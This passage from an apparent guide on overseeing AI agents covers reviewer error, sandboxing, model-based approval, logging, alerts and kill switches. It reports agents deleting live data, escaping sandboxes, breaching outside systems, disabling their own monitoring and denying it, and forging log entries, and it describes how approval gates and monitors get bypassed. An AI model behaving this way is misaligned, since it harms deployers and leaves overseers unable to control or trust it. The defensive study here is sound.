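Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 participants. In one design, people made their own decision first. In others, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. For an agent's user, deciding first could also mean doing the whole job. A quicker version would be to write down the expected result, such as which files should change, before reading what the agent did.

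Training has had mixed results. The doctors were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction, but everyone in that trial had the training, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without it. Feedback on one's own mistakes looks more promising. In the programming trial, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the last three, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the software, because everyone received the feedback. Their confidence did not match their results any better than before.

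In an older experiment, the effect of accountability depended on what people were accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A company should not expect the same benefit if it tells staff they are responsible for an agent's mistakes but measures how quickly they clear the queue. Accountability also cannot help a reviewer who sees only the short description in the table, because that description does not contain the evidence of harm.

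### Losing the skill to check

Skilled people catch more errors, so the loss of skill that Bainbridge described would also make people worse at checking. Mitchell and colleagues review research suggesting that using AI causes such a loss. The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the screen.

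*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a relative fall of about a fifth.

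The study is observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in the patients, the workload or something else at the centres during those months could have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but could not adjust for those they did not measure. Three months is also a short time for a skill to fade, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the software's prompts, though either would be a problem for a hospital whose software fails.

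The study measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which is different from noticing that the AI has missed one. The two abilities probably overlap, because a doctor who relies on the AI's highlighting to find growths will not see one it leaves out. A separate study is needed to find out whether software developers lose skill in the same way. It could randomly assign some developers to do part of their work without an agent, then test everyone on planted mistakes several months later.

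### Why rare errors are harder to spot

People in these experiments encountered far more errors than they would at work. Half of the requests in the approval trial were harmful, four of the six programming tasks began with faulty code, and six of the seven tasks in the scheduling trial contained a mistake. By comparison, users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of requests, and many of the refused requests must be harmless.

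Rarity makes errors harder to catch even for someone who stays alert. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For harmless requests the impressions average 0, for harmful ones they average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should refuse every request above this threshold:

threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(number of harmless requests for each harmful one)

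If half the requests are harmful, the threshold is 1 and the reviewer stops 84% of the harmful ones. If 1% are harmful, the threshold rises to about 3.3 and the reviewer stops only about 10% of them. The reviewer can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but has learned that suspicious-looking requests are nearly always harmless.

The reviewer should lower the threshold again if missing a harmful request is worse than refusing a harmless one. If it is 99 times as bad, the reviewer should return to the threshold that stops 84% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. An employee who gets complaints about every delay, and never hears about most of the misses, has little reason to lower it.

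In visual search experiments, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects, in a simplified version of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The approval trial looks less encouraging at realistic error rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers behave as they did in the trial. Replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would stop about three more harmful requests, but it would also take nearly five more hours and lead reviewers to refuse about 58 more harmless requests. That would be worthwhile for requests that concern live customer data, but not for those that concern a test folder. In practice, the change would probably stop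 fewer than three more harmful requests, because reviewers who rarely saw one would read less carefully.

The laboratory differed from the office in other ways that matter. Sessions in the approval and scheduling trials lasted about 15 to 20 minutes, too short to produce the boredom that builds up over weeks. Participants knew that researchers were recording them, and in the programming trial they wore eye-tracking glasses. These conditions should make people more careful than usual. However, participants also worked on unfamiliar material and had nothing to lose. An engineer who has run a database for years may recognise its name in a command that a volunteer would approve. A workplace might therefore do better than the trials, although their results are probably optimistic for tired staff checking unfamiliar work.

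Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so screening software inserts false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. This keeps screeners used to finding weapons and shows which screeners miss them. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more targets during the long stretches when they were rare.

A deployer could do the same by mixing harmful requests into an agent's approval prompts and using software to block any that someone approves. None of the agent trials tested this, but Dissanayake and colleagues have some evidence on how long the alertness might last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are tiny, and the second group contained only six people, but if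 alertness fades that fast, an occasional test will not maintain it.

Planted errors would also let a deployer measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted requests in a month, their catch rate is about 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. This estimate covers only the kinds of error the company thought to plant, and reviewers probably catch a smaller share of more unusual ones.

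## Limiting what an agent can do and asking people less often

Even the best-informed reviewers in the approval trial let through about a quarter of the harmful requests. A deployer therefore has to limit the damage a harmful request can do if it is approved, and ask people to review only the few decisions that need their attention.

Researchers have tested some of the available practices. Others are supported by incidents they would have prevented, which is weaker evidence because nobody knows how often the same practice was in place and made no difference. Engineers recommend the rest based on their experience with ordinary software.

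### Giving the agent less to break

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task needs. The evidence for it comes from incidents. Narrower access would have prevented the losses at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's mailbox. The basic claim hardly needs a trial, because an agent can't delete a database using a key that doesn't permit deletion. It is less certain that people will keep a limit once it interferes with their work.

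In 41 of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found a sandbox that was poorly suited to the work, for example because it blocked ordinary tests while leaving the files inside it unprotected. Several products offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and people who see that offer too often may turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

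Short-lived credentials, which stop working after a set time such as an hour, mainly protect against an agent using keys it finds by accident or by searching. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and OpenAI reports that one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. If those keys had expired within an hour, they would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them. But an agent can misuse a key it is supposed to have in much less than an hour. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. This evidence also comes from incidents.

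Written instructions are a poor substitute for either measure. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the controls built into the product. An automated count matched 16.6% of the rules to a control. People who checked a sample confirmed only about 35% of those matches, so the true share is probably nearer 6%. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which the product's permission patterns cannot inspect. A company that wants to enforce that rule needs separate software to scan for secrets.

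Separating test systems from live ones means giving each its own database and keys. The practice is old, and the Replit case supports it. But it protects live data only if the agent's keys can't reach that data. PocketOS's agent was working in a test copy when it deleted live data. A company can check the separation by signing in with the agent's credentials and trying to reach the live database.

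Access to backups needs to be limited too. A backup that the agent can delete with its credentials protects against a failed disk but not against the agent. Backups also need to be recent. A company that restores last night's copy loses at most a day of records, while PocketOS had to start from a copy three months old. The evidence again comes from incidents. Backups can't undo a leak, so keeping secrets out of the agent's reach matters even when every file is backed up.

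### A mistaken delete command, before and after

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clear old test data from its booking system. The agent runs on an engineer's laptop with her credentials. One hosting account holds the test database, the live database and the nightly backups, and her credentials allow the agent to delete all of them. The agent misreads a name and sends a delete command to the wrong place.

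The company then makes five changes. The agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the project folder. Its token works only on the test database and expires after an hour. The live database moves to a separate account, and the backups move to a third account from which neither the agent nor the engineer can delete anything. The agent can propose changes to the shared code but cannot make them itself.

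| What the command could delete | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The project folder | Lost, including unsaved work | The agent's copy is lost, but the original survives |
| The engineer's other files | Lost unless she has a backup | Out of reach |
| The test database | Lost | Lost, but a script can rebuild it |
| The live customer database | Lost | Out of reach |
| The nightly backups | Lost | Out of reach |
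| The shared code | Branches lost unless colleagues have copies | Out of reach |

After the changes, this mistake can waste a morning at most, so the company no longer depends on someone noticing, reading and understanding the command in time.

The agent still has one route to the live database. It could put the same mistaken command in a maintenance script and propose the script as a change to the shared code. If a colleague approves the change without reading it, the company's release system will run the script with full access.

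### Slowing down releases and runs

Staged release, a common practice for software in general, means giving a change to a small share of customers or servers first and extending it if nothing goes wrong. It works only if the first group is large enough to reveal the fault. If the company releases a change to 200 customers, 1% of its total, and the fault affects one customer in 500, there is only about a 33% chance that it affects any of the 200 (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰).

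It also does not protect against a script that deletes a database shared by several servers, because the first server to run the script deletes it for all of them. A delay before deletions become final, like the 48 hours Railway now allows, is better protection.

A deployer can widen an agent's access in the same way, first letting it read data, then change test data, and only later change live data. Each stage needs to give the agent a realistic amount of work, which Yue's test inbox may not have done.

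Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. They have to count effects, such as files deleted, because one command can delete thousands of files. One agent erased 48,218 files in under two minutes. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have held it to about 200, but a cap on the number of commands might not have helped. No rate limit would have saved PocketOS, which lost everything in one deletion. The support for rate limits therefore comes from only some incidents.

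Spending limits are usually set to prevent a large bill, but they also limit how long an agent can keep trying. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Many of those agents had tasks that may have been impossible, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary work. Still, there is little reason to let an agent continue after it has failed at a task for six hours.

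### A file system that can undo the agent's work

Zhong and colleagues responded to their 290 reports by building YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the computer's files. It has three parts:

1. Every change goes into a holding area. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, which the agent cannot do.
2. After each command, the software saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
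3. The user sets rules for particular files and folders. If a command tries to read a private key, for instance, the software can pause it and ask. This check has to come first because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.

A rule set on a file applies whatever command the agent uses, which closes the most common loophole in the reports. Developers already use a tool called Git to restore earlier versions of code, but it covers only selected files within a project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

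The researchers tested the design on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a release script deleted the source folder, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The real files were still intact in all 11 tasks because YoloFS held the changes for the user to review.

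On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 per task to 0.4 with YoloFS. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 with its own sandbox, so YoloFS reduced interruptions compared with some products but not all.

YoloFS has been tested, unlike most of the other protective measures, but the tests were small. The 11 projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, and YoloFS's own designers wrote the tasks. No people took part, and software answered the prompts in the 112 routine tasks. The study therefore shows that YoloFS holds harmful changes for a person to review, but not that the person would reject them. A hurried user might well accept the same three harmful changes that the agent accepted. YoloFS also protects only files on the user's own computer, so it would not have helped PocketOS.

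### Which decisions to put to a person

A recent experiment gives the best measure of how much it helps to show people fewer prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts.

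The decline supports asking less often, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. But if fewer prompts only returned people to their early performance, they would still approve five out of six dangerous commands. Engineers working on their own projects may do better, but a company that reduces the number of prompts should also change what the prompts contain.

One way to cut approval prompts is to ask only about actions that nobody can reverse or that reach beyond the agent's own workspace, such as payments, messages to outsiders and changes to live data. In Anthropic's API records, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would ask about eight times a day. It is hard to recognise those eight among routine-looking commands. The evidence for this practice comes from Turan's simulation and from inference based on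 experiments like Anthropic's. Nobody seems to have compared how many harmful actions people catch in real work when they get few prompts and when they get many.

Showing people the consequence of an action has better support. Hossain and colleagues built their most successful prompt on four principles. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word. It names the exact tool, file and recipient, and the software checks again if any of these change after approval. It states the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. It links each claim to the recorded events and marks where evidence is missing.

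The request from the booking company's agent might read: "This deletes the live database with 20,000 customer records. You asked for old test data to be cleared." Most people would stop when they read that, but few would stop if they saw only a command with a database name that was wrong by a few letters.

Software must work out an action's consequence before it can show it. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor identified 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless ones. When the monitor was also allowed to block actions by itself, the number of runs in which harmful actions went ahead fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

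That is a larger reduction than any display achieved with people, though the two tests used different cases. The agents ran on small models, and the monitor had complete records. When some records were missing, the monitor caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and one agent finished only 77% of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and sending people the cases where the record is incomplete. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead a reviewer, though they have not yet tested this.

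A third option, common but largely untested as a safeguard, is to have people approve a plan instead of each step. Users reject many plans, and reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a wrong goal. However, an agent could still carry out a sensible plan, such as "clear the old test data", on the wrong database. A plan would offer more protection if software turned it into limits, so that an agent whose plan named only the test database had to ask before touching anything else.

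Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at chosen points, which seems to conflict with asking people less often. They also want deployers to rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. The two approaches are compatible if a person sees few prompts and cannot answer the serious ones by reflex. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people do not easily switch from habit to careful thought in the middle of a task. A rare, serious request should therefore look different from a routine one, and might require the user to type the name of the database. Mitchell and colleagues do not test their recommendations on people supervising agents. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer knows less about the job.

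### Handing approval to a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, another Claude model reviews and answers most requests in the user's place. Anthropic gives this reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

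The review has two stages. A quick first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and the model then reasons at length about the flagged actions. When it blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and usually tries something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot switch on auto mode or the mode that skips all checks, so downloaded code cannot loosen the rules this way.

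A reviewer can err by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's first pass alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If an agent took 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the first pass would miss about 0.7 dangerous actions and block about 850 harmless ones, while the full system would miss 1.7 and block about 40. Anthropic gave up some safety for far fewer interruptions, which suits everyday coding. A company whose agent works on a live payment system might prefer the stricter first pass alone.

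The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because the sample included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and so left out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

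*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested that weakness by giving auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions. Part of the reason is that about 37% of all actions never reached the reviewer. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder, reasoning that developers can check them later. The reviewer also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine. The tasks were deliberately vague, and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode.

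OpenAI's version, auto-review, covers requests to act outside the sandbox. It changes who answers these requests but not which actions need approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI staff's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

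| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's internal use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 20% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

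These systems' error rates depend so much on the cases that no single figure describes them. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, 89% against 13.6%. In Anthropic's flagged sessions from real use, the rate of serious, unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, but the people in those sessions chose their own mode and may have done different work. Both comparisons are between auto mode and typical users, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

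A reviewer built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent misreads a vague request as permission to delete something, a closely related model may misread it in the same way. The tester study offers slight evidence that even people and models make some of the same mistakes. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of these. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The overlap might be greater between two models from the same family.

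Using another company's model as the reviewer might catch more of an agent's dangerous actions, but nobody appears to have tested this. Daniel Vaughan (2026) cites data from GitHub suggesting that AI reviewers comment less on code written by the same company's product. However, those data cover code review rather than agents' actions, and fewer comments could also mean fewer faults.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to hidden instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without a reviewer, so the result is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because auto-review cut successful attacks from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since updated it. Willison (2026) would like to believe Anthropic's result but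 wants more independent confirmation.

OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments on the Hugging Face attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI has not published the number of runs or the share of dangerous actions flagged. Its claim is plausible for the break-ins but less clearly so for the message board. Agents first built the board with credentials OpenAI had given them, and auto-review does not examine actions that the sandbox already allows.

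Catching most of the actions might not have been enough either. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous request in ten, independently each time, and the software halts an agent after three refusals in a row. An agent that keeps trying has a 27% chance of getting a request through (1 − 0.9³). About 190 of the 700 or so agents that joined the attack would succeed.

OpenAI has since added protections that do not rely on a model's judgement. High-risk tests must now run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network limits, and OpenAI is isolating or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

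## Turning logs into action

Limits on an agent's access sometimes fail, and the deployer then has to notice and stop the agent. The booking company's agent, for example, is supposed to clear old data from the test database. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, it finds a forgotten key in an old file, connects to the live database and starts deleting about 50 bookings a minute, mistaking them for test data. If nobody looks at the log until 9:00, the agent will already have deleted all 20,000 of the company's bookings by 8:50.

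### Records the agent cannot change

A company can only log the agents it knows about. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that a review at the US Department of Agriculture found that 73 of the department's 82 identified AI uses had no authorisation to operate and did not appear in its cybersecurity tracking system.

For each action, the log should identify the agent, the person who started it, the credential it used, the exact command and the result. A log that names only the engineer's account can't show whether the engineer or the agent deleted the bookings.

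The agent must also be unable to change the log or switch off the alerts that depend on it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system while carrying out other tasks, and one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) adds that this happened during two internal coding tasks and affected nobody outside the company, and that OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation. An agent might remove an alert to avoid being watched or because the alert got in the way of its task, but the company loses the alert either way. Earlier that month, METR had argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as their most critical security systems.

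The booking company could send each log entry, as it is written, to a separate account where the agent's credentials can add entries but not edit or delete them. Someone who did not start the agent should have to approve any change to the alert rules. These measures don't stop an agent from creating false entries at the source, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, so the database should keep its own record of who connected and what they deleted.

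A monitoring system that has stopped working looks much like one with nothing to report. One safeguard is to send a harmless test event every hour and raise an alert if it does not arrive. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work.

### What should raise an alert

"Unusual activity" is too vague for an alert rule. The booking company could instead have its software send an alert whenever an agent uses a credential that nobody issued for its task. That rule would catch the agent at 2:10, before most of the damage.

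Another option is a tripwire, such as a fake key left where an agent might find it if it strays from its task. No legitimate task needs the key, so an alert about its use will rarely be false. But a tripwire doesn't help if the agent finds a real key first. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires too.

OpenAI uses AI models to look for misconduct that simple rules cannot describe. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system with several layers, also described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, accepting some false alarms in order to miss less. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the wider transcript and reconstructs what happened, and people handle the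 cases that may need intervention. The most closely watched work, including advanced training runs and internal coding, skips the classifiers and goes directly to the reviewing model.

### Why random reading misses rare events

A company that can't read every transcript might read a random sample. Until last summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

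Anthropic's later search of 141,006 runs shows how little a sample would have found. Six of those runs involved a break-in. If reviewers read *n* runs at random, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the six is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − n/141,006)⁶

Reading 1,000 runs gives about a 4% chance of reaching a break-in. A 50% chance requires reading about 15,400 runs, and a 95% chance requires about 55,400. At five minutes each, 15,400 transcripts would take one person 32 working weeks to read, and that person would still have to recognise the break-in.

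Finding one bad run is also easier than finding every incident. Four of the six runs attacked the same company. A sample of 15,400 runs would have a 37% chance of including at least one of those four, but only an 11% chance of including the single run that published a malicious software package.

Even a fairly crude automated search does much better. A search that flagged five of the six bad runs and, by mistake, 0.5% of the harmless ones would leave reviewers about 710 transcripts to read, five of which would matter. Reading them would take 59 hours at the same pace. Anthropic ran a targeted search of this kind, checking for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

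Reading a random sample of logs is a good way to estimate the rate of a common problem. If an agent oversells its work in 2% of sessions, a sample of 200 will include about four examples. If a sample of 300 includes none, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. That would be reassuring about overselling but not about break-ins, which could be ruinous even if they happened only once in 20,000 runs.

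Reading a random sample of logs can also reveal what an automated search misses. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first layer of review for further review, according to NDTV Profit. A single missed event has only a 5% chance of being selected, but if the first layer misses the same kind of event 100 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be.

### A named reader with authority to stop the work

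A specific person should be responsible for answering each alert. Knight Capital's 97 emails went to a group, and nobody acted on them. After Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked the company whether anyone had collected the network logs of its test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Any deployer should be able to name the person responsible on each shift, and a backup in case that person doesn't respond.

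Written severity levels save that person from having to decide at 2:10 in the morning how serious an alert is. The booking company's levels might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who is told | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent repeats a failed command 50 times | The agent's owner, next working day | The run continues up to its spending limit |
| Medium | The agent asks for access outside its task | The agent's owner, within an hour | Software refuses the request and pauses the run |
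| High | The agent uses a key nobody gave it, or its log goes silent | The on-call engineer, at any hour | Software cuts off the agent after five minutes |

Under the last rule, the company would lose about 250 bookings. If the engineer first had to spend an hour finding a manager, it would lose about 3,000. The on-call engineer therefore needs permission in advance to stop any agent, including one that belongs to a more senior colleague. Restarting is less urgent, so the company can reserve that decision for someone who has looked into the cause and is not responsible for meeting the deadline.

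### Stopping an agent, and practising it

Closing an agent's window may not stop its work, because the agent may have launched other agents, scheduled jobs for later or created new accounts. On July 20, OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The same day, they also blocked the hacking test from running, but the company did not report that all work involving that family of models was shut down until July 23, and even then it had missed one version.

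An emergency stop should end the agent's process and cut off its credentials and network access. It must work from a system the agent can't control, and from wherever the on-call person is. Summer Yue had a working control, but it was on a computer in another room. Responders should save the records before wiping anything, as OpenAI did with Artifactory's storage on July 5.

A company can only know whether its procedure for stopping an agent works by testing it. In a drill, the company has an agent do something harmless that matches a high-severity rule, without warning the on-call staff, and times each step until the agent has lost its access. At least one drill should take place on a weekend, because Hugging Face's alerts failed to reach anyone fast enough on a weekend. Another should be run without the engineer who built the system.

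A failed drill is an easy way to learn that a stop doesn't work, but a run of successful drills is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A stop that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The evidence for drills also comes from incidents like these, where practice would probably have exposed a weakness, and not from a trial comparing companies that run drills with companies that don't.

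### OpenAI's new rules

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment themselves. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

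The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the on-call staff traced a genuine alert to OpenAI's own agents and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Under the new rule, if the alert had been severe enough to page them, they would have had to stop, because they could have continued only by showing that the alert was false.

OpenAI also plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan covers who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. In July the leaders handling the break-in did not know about the message board that other staff had found, so clear rules about who decides would have helped only if those leaders had also been told about it. When OpenAI published the plan in August, it was still developing a way to halt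 tests across the whole company and a system to end them automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

These response times can work against an attack that builds up over hours. If a notification takes 30 minutes and staff use the full 30 minutes to investigate, an agent has an hour to act. At the agents' pace on July 11, that is enough for about 320 actions. OpenAI's agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a pause after an hour could have prevented much of the damage there, but it would have come far too late for PocketOS.

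In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. It has since tested that claim by replaying the recorded activity. In the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

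The replay is better evidence than an unsupported claim, but a fair test would use an attack the designers had not studied. The replay also could not show whether staff would have stopped the run.

The timing is also puzzling. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying that the warning would have come well before its models could access external services. According to OpenAI's own technical report, agents reached the public internet just after midnight on July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems about 76 hours later, at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. An alert about 30 hours before that extraction would have come late on July 9. By then, agents had already run commands in an application belonging to an outside customer of Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI may be counting from a later escape, in which case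 its warning would have protected Hugging Face but not the first outsider affected.

In September, an OpenAI model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. That was much faster than the nine days OpenAI took to learn of its part in the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI seems to have been less able to stop the model than to detect it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

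Outsiders have also tested AI companies' monitoring for weaknesses. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported in October that they had found new vulnerabilities. METR had reached a similar result at Anthropic in March. Such tests can improve monitoring, but they also suggest that neither company should assume its monitoring will catch a capable agent that tries to avoid it.

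### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops it from running, ends the task and then alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, modified so that training does not reward the model for evading it.

Automatic stopping removes the half-hour staff spend deciding what to do, and it works even when nobody is awake. It suits tests, because stopping a harmless one by mistake wastes only that run. In ordinary business use, stopping an agent can itself do harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two systems might leave both incomplete, so a company may need a way to pause the agent at a safe point or reverse what it has done. The classifier also stops only the behaviour it detects.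 Anthropic's wider monitoring of its staff's agents, which it expanded at the same time, reviews the agents' work afterwards.

Anthropic has asked outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt similar practices. They should check before every test that the environment is sealed, watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes outside its scope. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. These measures address the cause of the July incidents, a misunderstanding over internet access, more directly than a faster alert would.

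Better tests before release cannot replace monitoring the agents. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. It has added a test with a deliberately misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution.

### What monitoring costs

False alarms cost staff time, and under OpenAI's rule they can also halt work. A pause is worth making if:

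chance that the alert is real × loss the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

If a pause costs $5,000 and would prevent a $2 million loss, pausing for every alert pays off as long as more than one alert in 400 is real. People who have seen hundreds of false alerts will find it hard to pause for the next one. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A deployer could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check some of them.

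Monitoring also exposes private information. A coding agent's transcript may contain an engineer's offhand messages, a customer's records and passwords the agent came across. Copying it all to a central log creates another place where it can be stolen, and managers could use it to judge employees who thought they were only debugging code. A company can remove passwords before storage, have software search the full text, and show people only the flagged parts. It should also tell staff what it records and log who reads the transcripts.

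*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reports based on public data leave out sensitive but useful records, such as an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) or browser history. Deleting those records quickly protects people's privacy, but it also prevents investigators from establishing the cause when something goes wrong.

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete logs, at least text logs. A company with 1,000 agent runs a day, each producing two megabytes of text, would accumulate about 730 gigabytes in a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, it would then pay about $15 a month. Screenshots and full network recordings could cost a hundred times as much, so the company might keep those for a shorter period. But any retention period should be longer than problems usually take to surface. Anthropic's earliest break-in was about three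 months old when the company found it, so a rule to delete transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence.

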